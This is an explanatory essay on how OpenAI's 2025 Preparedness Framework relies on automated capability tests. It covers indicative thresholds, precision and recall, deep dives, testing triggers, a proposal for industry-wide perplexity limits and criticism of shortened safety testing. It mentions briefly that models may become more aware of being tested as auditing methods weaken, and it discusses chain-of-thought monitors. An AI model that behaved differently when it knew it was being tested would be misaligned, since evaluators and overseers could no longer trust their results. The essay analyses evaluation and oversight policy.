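# Automated evaluations as the basis for OpenAI's frontier risk decisions

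## How OpenAI's 2025 framework uses automated tests

The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's policy for measuring whether its AI models have become dangerously capable and deciding which safeguards they need. OpenAI released a beta version in December 2023 and replaced it with version 2 on 15 April 2025. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only "severe harm", which means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Version 2 remained in use well into 2026. In May of that year, OpenAI (2026) called the framework "the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. In September it applied the framework's definitions to a model named Astra, though by then it was rewriting the framework, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

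OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability under the framework: help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI self-improvement, meaning the acceleration of AI research by AI itself. Each has two thresholds. A model reaches High when it could significantly widen an existing route to severe harm, and OpenAI may then release it only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model reaches Critical when it could open a route to severe harm that has no precedent, and OpenAI must then have safeguards in place while it is still developing the model, whether or not it means to release it. For the three categories the thresholds come to this:

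| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known threat, over and above the tools of 2021 | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole making of a threat through connected equipment with no human involved |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating entire operations against reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and executes new kinds of attack from a general goal alone |
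| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, against a 2024 baseline | Automates AI research fully, as shown by a superhuman research agent or by progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months |

Every cell of that table describes a possible real-world event, not a test score. Running a model on a set of questions cannot settle whether a novice could make a pathogen with its help, and nobody should complete the experiment that would test this directly. OpenAI therefore uses proxies, which are easy to measure and stand in for the real concern. For example, a test might measure how well a model answers questions about failed laboratory procedures, in place of whether a person succeeds in the laboratory.

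This dependence on proxies begins with the choice of categories. OpenAI tracks an ability only if it meets five criteria: the harm must be plausible, severe, new, and either immediate or irremediable, and the company must be able to build or adopt tests of capabilities that "closely track" the potential for severe harm. The release tests therefore leave out, by design, any danger that nobody yet knows how to measure. Abilities that don't meet all five criteria, such as long-range autonomy, go onto a list of Research Categories, which OpenAI studies but does not have to measure at each release.

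### Which models take the tests

The framework applies to any new or updated deployment with "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" whose risks an existing Safeguards Report does not already address. (A Safeguards Report is OpenAI's written account of the protections around a model and how well they work.) OpenAI gives four examples:

- every frontier model that it plans to release outside the company
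- any agentic system, one that acts over many steps on its own, that substantially advances the frontier of capability, even if only staff will use it
- a significant change in how an existing model is available, such as letting customers train it further or publishing its weights
- small updates, and distilled models (smaller models that learn to imitate a larger one), that turn out to be unexpectedly more capable

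OpenAI has to test a model only if somebody first judges that it has a plausible chance of reaching a threshold. This is awkward for small updates, because it is hard to see how anyone would notice an unexpected jump in capability without testing for it. In doubtful cases the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal group of OpenAI leaders, decides whether the framework covers the model. According to a footnote, a model that OpenAI distils, fine-tunes or compresses from one it has already judged to be below High will ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe that capability has grown significantly.

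The rule also doesn't quite match its first example. Read literally, the rule does not cover a model if the only threshold it could plausibly reach is one that an existing Safeguards Report already handles. Yet the first example is "every frontier model" for outside release. OpenAI surely intended the broader reading. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the announcement that accompanied version 2, it promised to keep publishing its findings "with each frontier model release", which it could hardly do without testing each one.

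### Scalable evaluations and deep dives

OpenAI uses two forms of capability test. The first, scalable evaluations, are automated tests of "proxies that approximate" whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, which is a statement about real-world effects like those in the table above. Each evaluation has an indicative threshold, a score that OpenAI sets in advance as a sign that a model may have reached the capability threshold.

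OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card*, the published test report for the first models launched under version 2, describes typical automated tests. For one biology test, OpenAI converted 108 multiple-choice questions about published laboratory protocols into short-answer questions. Each question presents a protocol with a glaring error planted in it and describes what went wrong in the lab, and the model has to say how to fix the procedure. For a cybersecurity test, the model gets either a virtual machine with hacking tools and a piece of vulnerable software or a code-breaking puzzle, and has to recover a hidden string of text called a flag. OpenAI runs each challenge 16 times and reports the share that the model solves given 12 attempts. Another OpenAI model marks the answers to a set of long-form biology questions, and OpenAI checked its marks against those of a biosecurity expert. These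 tests are scalable in the sense that, once built, they take very little expert time to run on the next model. OpenAI aims to measure the full ability that a determined attacker could draw out of the model, and treats the scores as a lower bound on that ability.

Deep dives are slower studies. They can include red-teaming, in which human experts try to get dangerous help from the model, laboratory trials, assessments by outside organisations, or anything else the SAG requests. OpenAI's descriptions of their purpose do not quite match. In explaining why it revised the framework, OpenAI calls deep dives "periodic" and says they validate the automated tests. It also wrote in the announcement that experts would make sure the automated tests "are measuring the right things". But in the section of the framework that defines them, deep dives provide further evidence for a finding about whether a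 model has crossed a threshold. Neither that section nor the one on decisions specifies how often they should happen.

Version 2 of the framework contains a procedure for checking models, but only a statement of intent about checking the automated tests themselves. Checking a model requires a deep dive only when the automated result leaves room for doubt. To check a test, OpenAI would need to conduct deep dives on some schedule, both on models that the test cleared and on models that it flagged.

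### From a score to a decision

Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, "every covered model undergoes the suite of Scalable Evaluations" before deployment. Staff then compile the results, with any observations that affect how to interpret them, into a Capabilities Report and submit it to the SAG. The SAG can determine that the model has crossed a capability threshold and recommend the corresponding safeguards, determine that it has not crossed one, or recommend a deep dive if it needs more evidence.

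OpenAI writes that if a model's scores stay below the indicative thresholds, the SAG "may conclude" that the model has reached neither High nor Critical, and advise that nothing more need be done. The SAG can still order a deep dive on such a model, but it can also clear the model without any human expert examining it. The automated results can therefore be the only test evidence behind a release.

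The framework does not require the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) to find that a model has crossed a capability threshold, or even to order a deep dive, when scores exceed the indicative level. The scores inform the SAG's determination, which also reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", including evidence about how sound the tests are. Even when automated scores suggest that a model has, or is approaching, Critical capability, the SAG has "discretion over when to request deep dive evaluations". "When" could refer only to timing, which would make a deep dive mandatory eventually, but nothing else in the text supports that reading.

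This looseness has some merit. Test questions leak into training data and some tests turn out to be broken, so a rule that tied safeguards mechanically to a score would inherit those faults. But OpenAI can also use holistic judgement to dismiss an inconvenient score. Fixing the indicative thresholds in advance partly guards against this, because somebody then has to explain why the score should not count. That explanation stays mostly inside the company. OpenAI undertakes to document the SAG's decisions and reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary. Outside evaluators are involved only if OpenAI deems that a deployment warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible".

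"OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or a designee, makes the final decisions. These include whether to release a model and whether to accept the risk that remains after safeguards. Leadership also appoints the SAG's members and chair, and it can decide without the SAG's participation. A board committee oversees this process, and the board may reverse a decision.

Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) centred their critique on these arrangements in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*. They graded the framework's provisions, from weakest to strongest, by whether they allow, encourage, request or demand something, and defined a demand as a provision nobody can work around. On their reading, the framework requests tests for a small minority of AI risks, demands them for none, and allows the chief executive to bypass them.

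The result about demands is less striking than it sounds, because no voluntary policy could meet that standard. A company can always set aside a document it wrote for itself. The claim about bypassing is stronger but too broad. The text allows a decision without the SAG, but it still requires every covered model to go through the automated suite. The gap is that leadership may release a model before the SAG has reviewed the scores. A forum review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, was more favorable about the structure and found version 2 clearer than its predecessor on how tests and safeguards fit together. It still concluded that the document "isn't much of a commitment", because the sections on safeguards generally don't specify how much assurance OpenAI needs.

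### High precision and high recall

OpenAI does set a standard for its tests. They are to give "high precision and high recall indications" of whether a model has reached a capability threshold. Both terms come from the statistics of sorting cases into two groups, here models that truly have the dangerous capability and models that do not:

recall = dangerous models that the tests flag ÷ all dangerous models

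precision = dangerous models that the tests flag ÷ all models that the tests flag

Suppose that OpenAI tests 20 models, of which 5 have High capability. The suite flags 4 of those 5 and 2 of the others, so recall is 4/5, or 80%, and precision is 4/6, or about 67%. If OpenAI lowers the indicative thresholds so that the suite flags 9 models, including all 5 with High capability, recall rises to 100% and precision falls to 5/9, or about 56%.

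The tests are equally good in both cases, and only the cut-off differs. Where to set it depends on the consequences of each kind of error. A false alarm leads to a delay and either a deep dive or safeguards that the model did not need. A miss means that OpenAI releases a model with High capability as though it did not have that capability. When a slower, better test follows a quick one, it makes sense to set the quick test's cut-off low and use the slower test to rule out false alarms. OpenAI asks for both figures to be high and does not say which it would give up first.

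The framework gives no values or targets for precision or recall, and no method of estimating them. It also gives no numerical indicative thresholds. The biology and cybersecurity sections of the o3 and o4-mini system card give none either, although OpenAI writes there that it compares hacking scores with "the thresholds established by the Preparedness Framework".

The published results include comparisons with human experts, which help readers interpret the scores but don't show whether a model crossed a threshold. One multiple-choice test covers tacit laboratory knowledge, which practitioners learn at the bench and seldom write down. Every model that OpenAI plotted except the older o3-mini beat 63%, the score at the 80th percentile of experts with doctorates, but no o3 or o4-mini model beat 80%, the experts' consensus score. o3 therefore exceeded the indicative threshold if it was 63%,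 but not if it was 80%. In cybersecurity, o3 solved 59% of the professional-level challenges. OpenAI concluded that neither o3 nor o4-mini could "sufficiently succeed" at them, but readers cannot tell what success rate would have been sufficient.

The SAG determined that neither model reached High in any category. It may well have been right, but outsiders cannot check this against the indicative thresholds OpenAI set beforehand, because OpenAI has not published them. For major deployments, OpenAI commits to publishing the scope of its testing, its evaluations in each category and its reasoning, with redactions where necessary, but it does not commit to publishing the thresholds.

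Publication would not solve everything, because recall is hard even for OpenAI to measure. Computing it requires knowing how many models were truly dangerous, including those the tests missed. When OpenAI wrote version 2, it believed this number was zero, because its evaluations had so far indicated that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, were not capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology or cybersecurity. If so, "high recall" was still only a hope, because the tests had never been run on a dangerous model and their recall was 0/0, which is undefined.

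Once some models cross a threshold, OpenAI can calculate recall, provided it has an independent way to learn which ones they are. Deep dives are the obvious way to find out. But if the SAG orders them mainly for models with worrying automated scores, OpenAI will never discover the models that the tests wrongly cleared, and recall will look perfect however poor the tests are. Medical statisticians call this verification bias, which arises when only patients with a positive screening result get a biopsy. Running deep dives on some models with low scores as well would correct it. Version 2 allows the SAG to order these but does not require it to.

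### The testing trigger of 2023

The first version of the framework, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), committed the company to evaluating models "as often as needed to catch any non-trivial capability change" before, during and after training. This included evaluating them after any ">2x effective compute increase or major algorithmic breakthrough". Only the compute trigger had a numerical threshold.

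Effective compute usually means the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. If a new method gets the same result from half the computation, effective compute doubles on the same hardware. A trigger based on effective compute works well while models improve through larger training runs, because a much better model then requires a much larger run. A company has to plan such a run long in advance, and each doubling is a natural point to stop and test.

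Reasoning models such as o1 and o3 weakened that link. OpenAI makes them by further training an existing model to work through a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. They can also do better by spending more computation on each answer, which adds nothing to training compute. OpenAI writes that advances in reasoning "can unlock new capabilities without as much training as the previous paradigm", and in the announcement it describes improving its models "sometimes without major new training runs".

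As a hypothetical example, if the original training run takes 100 units of computation and each round of reasoning training takes 10, the total after one round is 1.1 times the original. OpenAI could run ten such rounds, and release a better model after each, without exceeding the doubling specified in the trigger.

If effective compute includes gains from reasoning, as perhaps it should since better training methods are algorithmic improvements, OpenAI has to test a model to learn how much its effective compute has grown. That growth then can't serve as the signal to run the tests. The clause about a "major algorithmic breakthrough" helps with the introduction of reasoning training, but much less with the many small refinements that follow. The general duty to catch any non-trivial change still applies and is sensible, but it doesn't specify when to test.

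Version 2 ties the tests to a model's release, which is hard to overlook, and drops the reference to compute, so every frontier release takes the automated suite, however little training went into it. But the rule for the period before release is looser. A model at Critical needs safeguards during development, while the duty to run the suite applies "prior to deployment". A separate clause covers testing during training, and under it OpenAI selects a checkpoint (a saved copy of the unfinished model) if its forecasts and threat models justify doing so. With o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI went beyond the release rule by running automated tests throughout training and on intermediate checkpoints, then again on the versions it meant to launch.

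## The case for automated tests at every release

OpenAI automates its capability tests mainly to keep pace with its releases. In the 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that it was "on the cusp" of systems that could do new science and would soon be able to create a meaningful risk of severe harm. A company in that position wants to catch the first model that crosses a threshold, but it doesn't know in advance which release that will be. If it improves its models often, it needs a test that is practical to run on all of them. OpenAI describes its automated suite as one that "can keep up with this faster cadence".

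Besides being fast, an automated test gives every model the same questions, marking and number of attempts, so a change in the score usually reflects a change in the model. Studies with people are harder to repeat exactly, because the participants differ from one study to the next and experts disagree about what counts as dangerous help. If a test is cheap, staff can also run it on many checkpoints and watch the trend. Suppose successive checkpoints score 30%, 38%, 47% and 55% on a test whose indicative threshold is 65%. None reaches the threshold, but staff now have good reason to begin a deep dive, or to start building safeguards, before the next checkpoint arrives.

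A study with human participants is much slower. Researchers have to recruit and train the participants, find laboratory space and wait for the experiments to run. If this takes six months and the company releases a model every month, the result describes a model that is six releases old. The 2025 laboratory trial in biology, for example, tested models that companies have since replaced. A late result still helps staff interpret automated scores. If novices got no real help from a model that scored 50%, the same score on the next model is a little less worrying. But the result comes too late to help the company decide whether to release the model that was tested.

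### A cheap screen before an expensive study

Deep dives can serve as a second stage, like the biopsy that follows a positive screening test. The quick automated tests can then produce a fair number of false alarms, but they must miss very few real risks.

To illustrate the benefit with invented numbers, suppose a company releases 12 models a year, and each has a 10% chance of having crossed a capability threshold. The automated suite flags 90% of the dangerous models (its recall) and 20% of the safe ones. Every flag leads to a deep dive, and deep dives are always right. Over a year the company should expect 1.2 dangerous releases and 10.8 safe ones. The table shows how the suite sorts them at 90% recall and at 60%.

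| Expected over one year | Recall 90% | Recall 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models flagged | 1.08 | 0.72 |
| Safe models flagged | 2.16 | 2.16 |
| Deep dives needed | 3.24 | 2.88 |
| Models passed | 8.76 | 9.12 |
| Dangerous models passed | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| Chance that a passed model is dangerous | 1.4% | 5.3% |

If the automated tests catch 90% of crossings, the company conducts about three deep dives a year instead of twelve and misses one crossing roughly every eight years. A pass then lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to 1.4%. If the tests catch 60%, the company misses a crossing about every two years, and a pass only halves the chance that the model is dangerous.

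Even the poor suite has some value. If the company had no automated tests, had capacity for three deep dives a year, and chose three of its twelve releases at random, it would miss three-quarters of the dangerous ones on average, or 0.9 a year. With the poor suite, it would miss 0.48 a year while doing slightly fewer deep dives. The company would presumably choose better than at random, for example by studying its largest new models, but model size is also a kind of screen, and reasoning models have made it less reliable.

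The company can't observe the bottom rows of the table, which are the ones that matter for safety. It can observe the number of deep dives, which is lower for the worse suite. A company that judged its tests by how much trouble they caused would therefore prefer the suite that misses four times as many dangerous models.

The example makes two generous assumptions. The first is that every flag leads to a deep dive, whereas OpenAI's framework leaves that decision to the SAG. The second is that deep dives are infallible. When a model has to fail both the automated suite and the deep dive before the company treats it as dangerous, overall recall is the product of the two tests' recalls. If deep dives detect only 80% of the dangerous models sent to them, a suite with 90% recall gives an overall recall of 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%, and the company misses 0.34 crossings a year instead of 0.12.

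The example is also misleading if one treats the twelve releases as independent. Successive models from one company resemble each other, and the company gives them the same tests, so a mistake on one model is likely to recur on the next. If ten releases in a row all had the dangerous capability and the suite's errors were independent, a suite with 90% recall would pass all ten with a probability of 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. But if there were a 10% chance that the suite had no questions on the skill that makes these models dangerous, and it worked perfectly otherwise, its recall would still be 90%. It would then pass all ten with a probability of 10%, the same as for a single model, so ten clean results would be no stronger evidence of safety than one.

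Real suites lie somewhere between these extremes. A company can move its suite towards the better one by adding tests that work in different ways, so that they're unlikely to miss the same problems. Running the same tests more often helps catch sudden changes, but it doesn't make the tests less likely to miss the same problems.

### The argument from a general factor

The case for automated tests has so far assumed that their recall is high. One argument for this assumption is that a single underlying ability accounts for most of the differences between models. If that is right, a test doesn't need to resemble a real attack very closely, because a model that does well on ordinary coding, science and reasoning questions will probably also do well at the dangerous tasks that nobody can safely test.

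The idea comes from psychology. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the others, and proposed that a general factor, which he called *g*, lay behind all the marks. Applied to AI models, the simplest version of his theory is:

score of model *i* on test *j* = average for test *j* + (weight of test *j* × *g* of model *i*) + remainder

Each model has one value of *g*, each test has one weight, and the remainder covers whatever is peculiar to that model on that test. If the remainders are small, a table of hundreds of scores contains little more information than a single column of *g* values. Broken tests and leaked answers would then matter less, because their effects would tend to average out over a large suite. Staff could also predict a model's score on a slow, expensive test from its scores on quick ones.

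Suppose that *g* accounts for 80% of the variance in models' scores on a biology test, and that these scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. The remainders then have a standard deviation of √0.2 × 10, or about 4.5 points. If they are normally distributed, a model with a predicted score of 60 will score above 64.5 about one time in six. Predictions this accurate are good enough for ranking models, but they leave plenty of doubt about whether a particular model has crossed a line.

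The 80% figure would also need careful interpretation. If researchers compare models from several years, almost every ability will appear to depend on a common factor, because newer models are better at nearly everything. Shoe size and reading ability are strongly correlated among schoolchildren in a similar way, because both increase with age. It is more relevant to compare models released at about the same time, where a developer may have trained one of them heavily on biology or hacking. The common factor could leave much of that model's ability unexplained in the area where the company most needs an accurate prediction.

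A deeper difficulty is that factor analysis relates tests to other tests. It can show that a model with high coding scores will probably have high biology scores, but not that a model with high biology scores would help a novice in a laboratory, unless the data include laboratory results.

### Jakub Pachocki's perplexity proposal

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist took the idea of a single measure much further, arguing in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the industry should compare models, and set shared safety standards, by how well they predict text (Pachocki, 2026). In his view, most AI techniques are ways of "harnessing" an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. Developers call this stage pretraining, and its product a base model. Prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning then bring out what the base model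 can do. If he is right, developers don't need to infer a general factor from hundreds of test scores, because they can measure its main source directly. Mint's *Explained* quotes him as hoping for "a shared benchmark for general intelligence".

The measure is perplexity. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token. To calculate perplexity, a developer takes some text that the model has not seen in training and looks up the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. For a text of *N* tokens:

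log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

Here *p*₁ is the probability the model assigned to the correct first token, *p*₂ the probability it assigned to the correct second token given the first, and so on up to the last. Log-perplexity is also called cross-entropy loss, and lower values mean better predictions. A model that always splits its probability evenly between two tokens, one of them correct, has a perplexity of 2 and a log-perplexity of ln 2, or 0.69.

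Pachocki published OpenAI's log-perplexity figures from GPT-3.5 onward. They come from a fixed snapshot of the company's own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Free Press Journal lists the abilities he associates with each level. The middle columns of this table convert his figures, assuming he uses natural logarithms. The "typical probability" is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigned to the correct tokens.

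| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability | Abilities at this level, according to Pachocki |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.69 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.48 | 40% | Productive use of step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Below 2.23 | Above 45% | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | A run of answers to long-standing mathematical problems |
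| 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | About 50% | Further abilities that OpenAI expects but cannot name |

The typical probability rose only from 37% to 47% between the original ChatGPT and a model that could produce original mathematics. Pachocki explains the large effect of this small change by saying that improvements in prediction eventually produce abilities the model previously lacked. He reports that OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for over a year when it upgraded to a model at about 0.76, which began to produce answers one after another.

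Pachocki fears that something similar could happen in AI research. Simple ideas in the field have often gone unnoticed for years, and if AI systems start finding them, pretraining could advance very rapidly "as soon as 2027". He also expects current methods of auditing models to get worse, and models to become more aware of being tested. He therefore wants developers to agree on common limits, based on perplexity "and other measurements", and to stay within them until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. One possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes out before answering. Once developers reached the milestone, the industry would agree on a further limit with its own conditions.

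This proposal has an advantage over OpenAI's existing automated tests because developers can measure perplexity without knowing what dangers to look for. Somebody has to think of a danger before writing a test for it, and Pachocki concedes that OpenAI may not be testing for whatever appears between 0.68 and 0.70. An agreed perplexity limit would give developers a reason to stop before a new ability appeared, even if the results of every specific test were still reassuring.

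But the same ignorance makes it hard to choose the limit. Pachocki acknowledges that nobody could have easily foreseen which abilities would appear at which scores. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a stronger comment by the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who said that nobody on Earth had predicted it. The figures in the table are labels that OpenAI attached to a curve after seeing what its models could do. They support the claim that new abilities will probably arrive as perplexity falls, but we can't tell from them whether a score of 0.70 or 0.74 would be dangerous.

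### Progress that perplexity leaves out

Pachocki himself names four weaknesses of perplexity as a shared measure:

- Developers train on different data and use different evaluation sets, so their scores are hard to compare.
- Perplexity doesn't correspond directly to any task that people care about.
- It leaves out advances made after pretraining, above all chain-of-thought reasoning, which makes a model far more capable without lowering its perplexity.
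- Nobody knows the lowest score that is possible, so it's unclear how much a given improvement means.

Of these omissions, reasoning is the most damaging for anyone who wants to base safety decisions on the score. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's curve shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. He infers that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, except for the larger GPT-4.5. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and he calls the gain from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 a huge leap.

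That flat stretch includes April 2025, when OpenAI dropped its compute-based testing trigger. A trigger based on perplexity alone would have had the same fault, since it would hardly have detected the change from GPT-4 to the reasoning models. A perplexity limit might even worsen the problem, since a developer that had reached it could still do as much reinforcement learning as it liked.

Pachocki can fairly reply that he proposed limits based on perplexity and other measurements, so other tests could cover what happens after pretraining. But perplexity would then supplement the automated capability tests and could not replace them.

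Perplexity looks like a better supplement than compute. Mowshowitz quotes Tenobrus, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR but was speaking personally. Tenobrus doubted that perplexity was exactly the right measure for pacing AI development but thought it much better than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration comes from using compute more efficiently. Ajeya Cotra, also of METR, called perplexity a natural metric to track and build limits around.

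Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, responded to Pachocki the same day by publishing a log-perplexity of 0.819 for the company's MAI-2 Base model, which he placed in the same range as the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Faisal (2026), in *Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard*, adds that Suleyman told employees the Microsoft model used about a quarter of the training compute. Nobody has independently verified this. If it is true, a compute limit would treat two nearly equal models very differently, while a perplexity limit would treat them alike.

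### Comparing scores between companies

Suleyman could make that comparison because Microsoft used the same tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens) as OpenAI and had OpenAI's permission to use its evaluation set. Other companies would find the comparison harder. O'Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, objects that the score varies with the tokenizer, its vocabulary size and the type of text, even between models of identical capacity.

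The tokenizer problem has a fairly simple solution, which Suleyman also mentions. Developers can divide the total loss by the number of bytes in the text instead of the number of tokens, and report the result in bits per byte. Suppose two models read the same 1,000-byte file. One splits it into 250 tokens with an average loss of 0.80, and the other into 200 longer tokens with an average loss of 1.00. Their log-perplexities differ, but both have a total loss of 200, so they predicted the file equally well. Dividing that total by ln 2 to convert it to bits, and then by 1,000, gives about 0.29 bits per byte for each model.

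Counting bytes doesn't correct for differences in training data. A company that trains heavily on code will do better on a test made of code, whatever the general quality of its model, and a company whose training data happens to include the test files will do better still. OpenAI also can't easily share its test with competitors, because the test consists of its own internal code. Pachocki accepts that code is a poor guide to the general ability of older models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, and he believes developers could find transferable measures if they committed to transparency.

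Mowshowitz thinks that comparisons between companies can wait, and that changes in perplexity from one model to the next within the same family matter most at first. He calls on Anthropic, Google and others to publish their figures even if nobody can compare them yet. A company could use its own figures to decide when to test its models more thoroughly, but companies could not agree on where to set a common limit until their figures were comparable.

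Even OpenAI's own curve may not be entirely consistent. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the figures don't correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A larger vocabulary usually means fewer tokens, each harder to predict, so an uncorrected change would probably make the later models look worse than they are and might account for some of the flat stretch. He also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but he notes that OpenAI admits it used only a small amount of held-out data.

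### Whether better prediction means more danger

O'Shei's more basic objection is that success at compressing a body of text "does not correlate cleanly with real-world risk, autonomy, or tool misuse". He argues that no one can tell from a low score what an agent will do with an API key, a credential that lets software use an online service. He would rather test whether models complete tasks, stay within the limits of their access and behave safely in isolated environments.

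He offers no data for the claim about correlation, and Pachocki's figures are some evidence against it, since OpenAI's models did gain hacking ability as their perplexity fell. But these figures cover only one company's models, and the score is only loosely linked to any particular danger. Pachocki largely concedes this when he lists the lack of a corresponding task among his measure's weaknesses. He argues that further progress on perplexity will still bring new abilities of some kind. That justifies caution at low scores, but once a model exists, someone still has to find out what it can do, and O'Shei's tests are much better suited to that.

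There is also a mathematical reason to be careful with perplexity. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026), published by a group at Google DeepMind ten months before Pachocki's post, proves that a model can get something wrong while its log-perplexity remains close to zero. The paper considers a model that has to copy a string of zeros and ones. For a broad class of transformers, the type of network behind current language models, changing one digit of a long input hardly changes the output. So a model that can confidently copy a very long string of zeros will also write a zero at the end when the last digit should be a one.

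The error barely affects the score, because log-perplexity is an average. Suppose the string has 1,000 digits and the model gives a probability of 0.999 to each correct digit except the last, to which it gives 0.001. The 999 correct predictions add about 1.0 to the total loss and the mistake adds 6.9. The average over the 1,000 digits is a log-perplexity of about 0.008, which is almost perfect even though the copy is wrong. Veličković and colleagues found the same general pattern in a small transformer they had trained for the task and in Google's Gemma 3 4B, though the Gemma results were noisier.

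This result weakens Pachocki's proposal less than it might seem to, because it concerns models that are less capable than their scores suggest. A safety limit based on such a score would stop a developer too early, which is a more tolerable mistake than stopping one too late.

Another result from the same paper is more troubling, because it can lead to misses. Perplexity rewards a model for being right and also for having the appropriate degree of confidence. Suppose that a model answers yes-or-no questions with accuracy *a*, and always gives its chosen answer the same probability *c*. Then:

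log-perplexity = −*a* ln *c* − (1 − *a*) ln(1 − *c*)

In a hypothetical example, a model that is right 80% of the time and 80% confident has a log-perplexity of 0.50. A second model that is right 85% of the time but 99% confident has a worse score of 0.70, despite being more accurate, because log-perplexity heavily penalizes confident mistakes. The second model would need to be right about 89% of the time to match the first. A limit based on perplexity might therefore restrict only the less accurate model.

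Veličković and colleagues followed many checkpoints of a model learning to predict parity (whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones). They found that the wrong model tended to win mainly when the test data differed from the training data. Pretraining directly pushes a model towards well-judged probabilities on text like its training data, so the problem should be modest for a company that tests its base models on similar text. It could be larger on a shared evaluation set that resembled some companies' training data more than others'.

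### The limit that nobody has set

It is hard to say how far apart two limits should be because the lowest possible score on OpenAI's test is unknown. Some text is unpredictable in principle, so no model can reach a log-perplexity of zero. If the floor is 0.6, an improvement from 0.80 to 0.70 removes half of the removable error. If the floor is 0.3, the same improvement removes only a fifth. Pachocki expects progress to look slower as models approach the floor, with smaller gains corresponding to larger leaps in intelligence. Evenly spaced limits would therefore become more permissive as models became most capable.

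Pachocki has not proposed a number for even the first limit, and according to PYMNTS he hasn't set a date either. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) relays a Reuters report that the proposal also doesn't specify the safety milestone, how it would be measured or who would verify it. These are large gaps, because a developer that has agreed to stop at a certain score needs to know what would allow it to start again. Without a defined milestone, it would face the same pressure to release as it does now and would have to judge for itself whether its monitoring was good enough.

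Faisal calls Microsoft the first volunteer for the idea of shared limits. But in the reply he quotes, Suleyman commits the company only to sharing its pretraining progress on a common evaluation set, not to stopping at any score.

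## The case that automated testing serves the release schedule

Critics of OpenAI's automated tests think the company adopted them because it was in a hurry to release. On 11 April 2025, four days before OpenAI published version 2 of its framework, the Financial Times reported that the company had cut the time staff and testing groups had to assess the safety of new models from months to days. The newspaper spoke to eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Testing had also become less thorough and had fewer resources. In 2023, testers had six months with GPT-4. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes a current tester who called the shorter period "reckless" and thought OpenAI should be getting more cautious.

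OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who leads its safety systems, thought the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. A former technical employee called it bad practice to test a checkpoint, an intermediate version of a model still in development. OpenAI said the checkpoints it tested were nearly identical to the models it launched.

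A shorter testing period doesn't prove that OpenAI did less testing, because computers can run many tests at once. The claim that testing had become less thorough is more serious, and some of the people who made it had worked on the testing themselves. OpenAI's reply explains how testing could become faster without becoming worse, but it isn't evidence that this happened.

The hurry also predates version 2. Windows Central cites a report that OpenAI rushed the launch of GPT-4o in 2024 and sent out invitations to the launch party before its safety team had run the tests. Version 2 may still have made short testing periods easier to defend.

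### Objections to the framework itself

One of the four reasons OpenAI gives for revising the framework is headed "More frequent deployments require scalable evaluations", which supports part of the critics' case. Critics could also cite a later passage, where OpenAI writes that the SAG will try to keep its recommendations on safeguards "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. Any company would want that, but the sections on measuring capabilities contain no opposing requirement, such as a minimum time for testing.

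The day after version 2 came out, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, proposed a "minimum testing period" for frontier AI in a post subtitled "When rushing wins, we all lose. Safety shouldn't put you behind." A company that tests for longer than its rivals lets them release first, and a minimum that applied to everyone would remove that disadvantage. It wouldn't ensure that testers used the time well, but it would be easier to enforce than a promise to be thorough.

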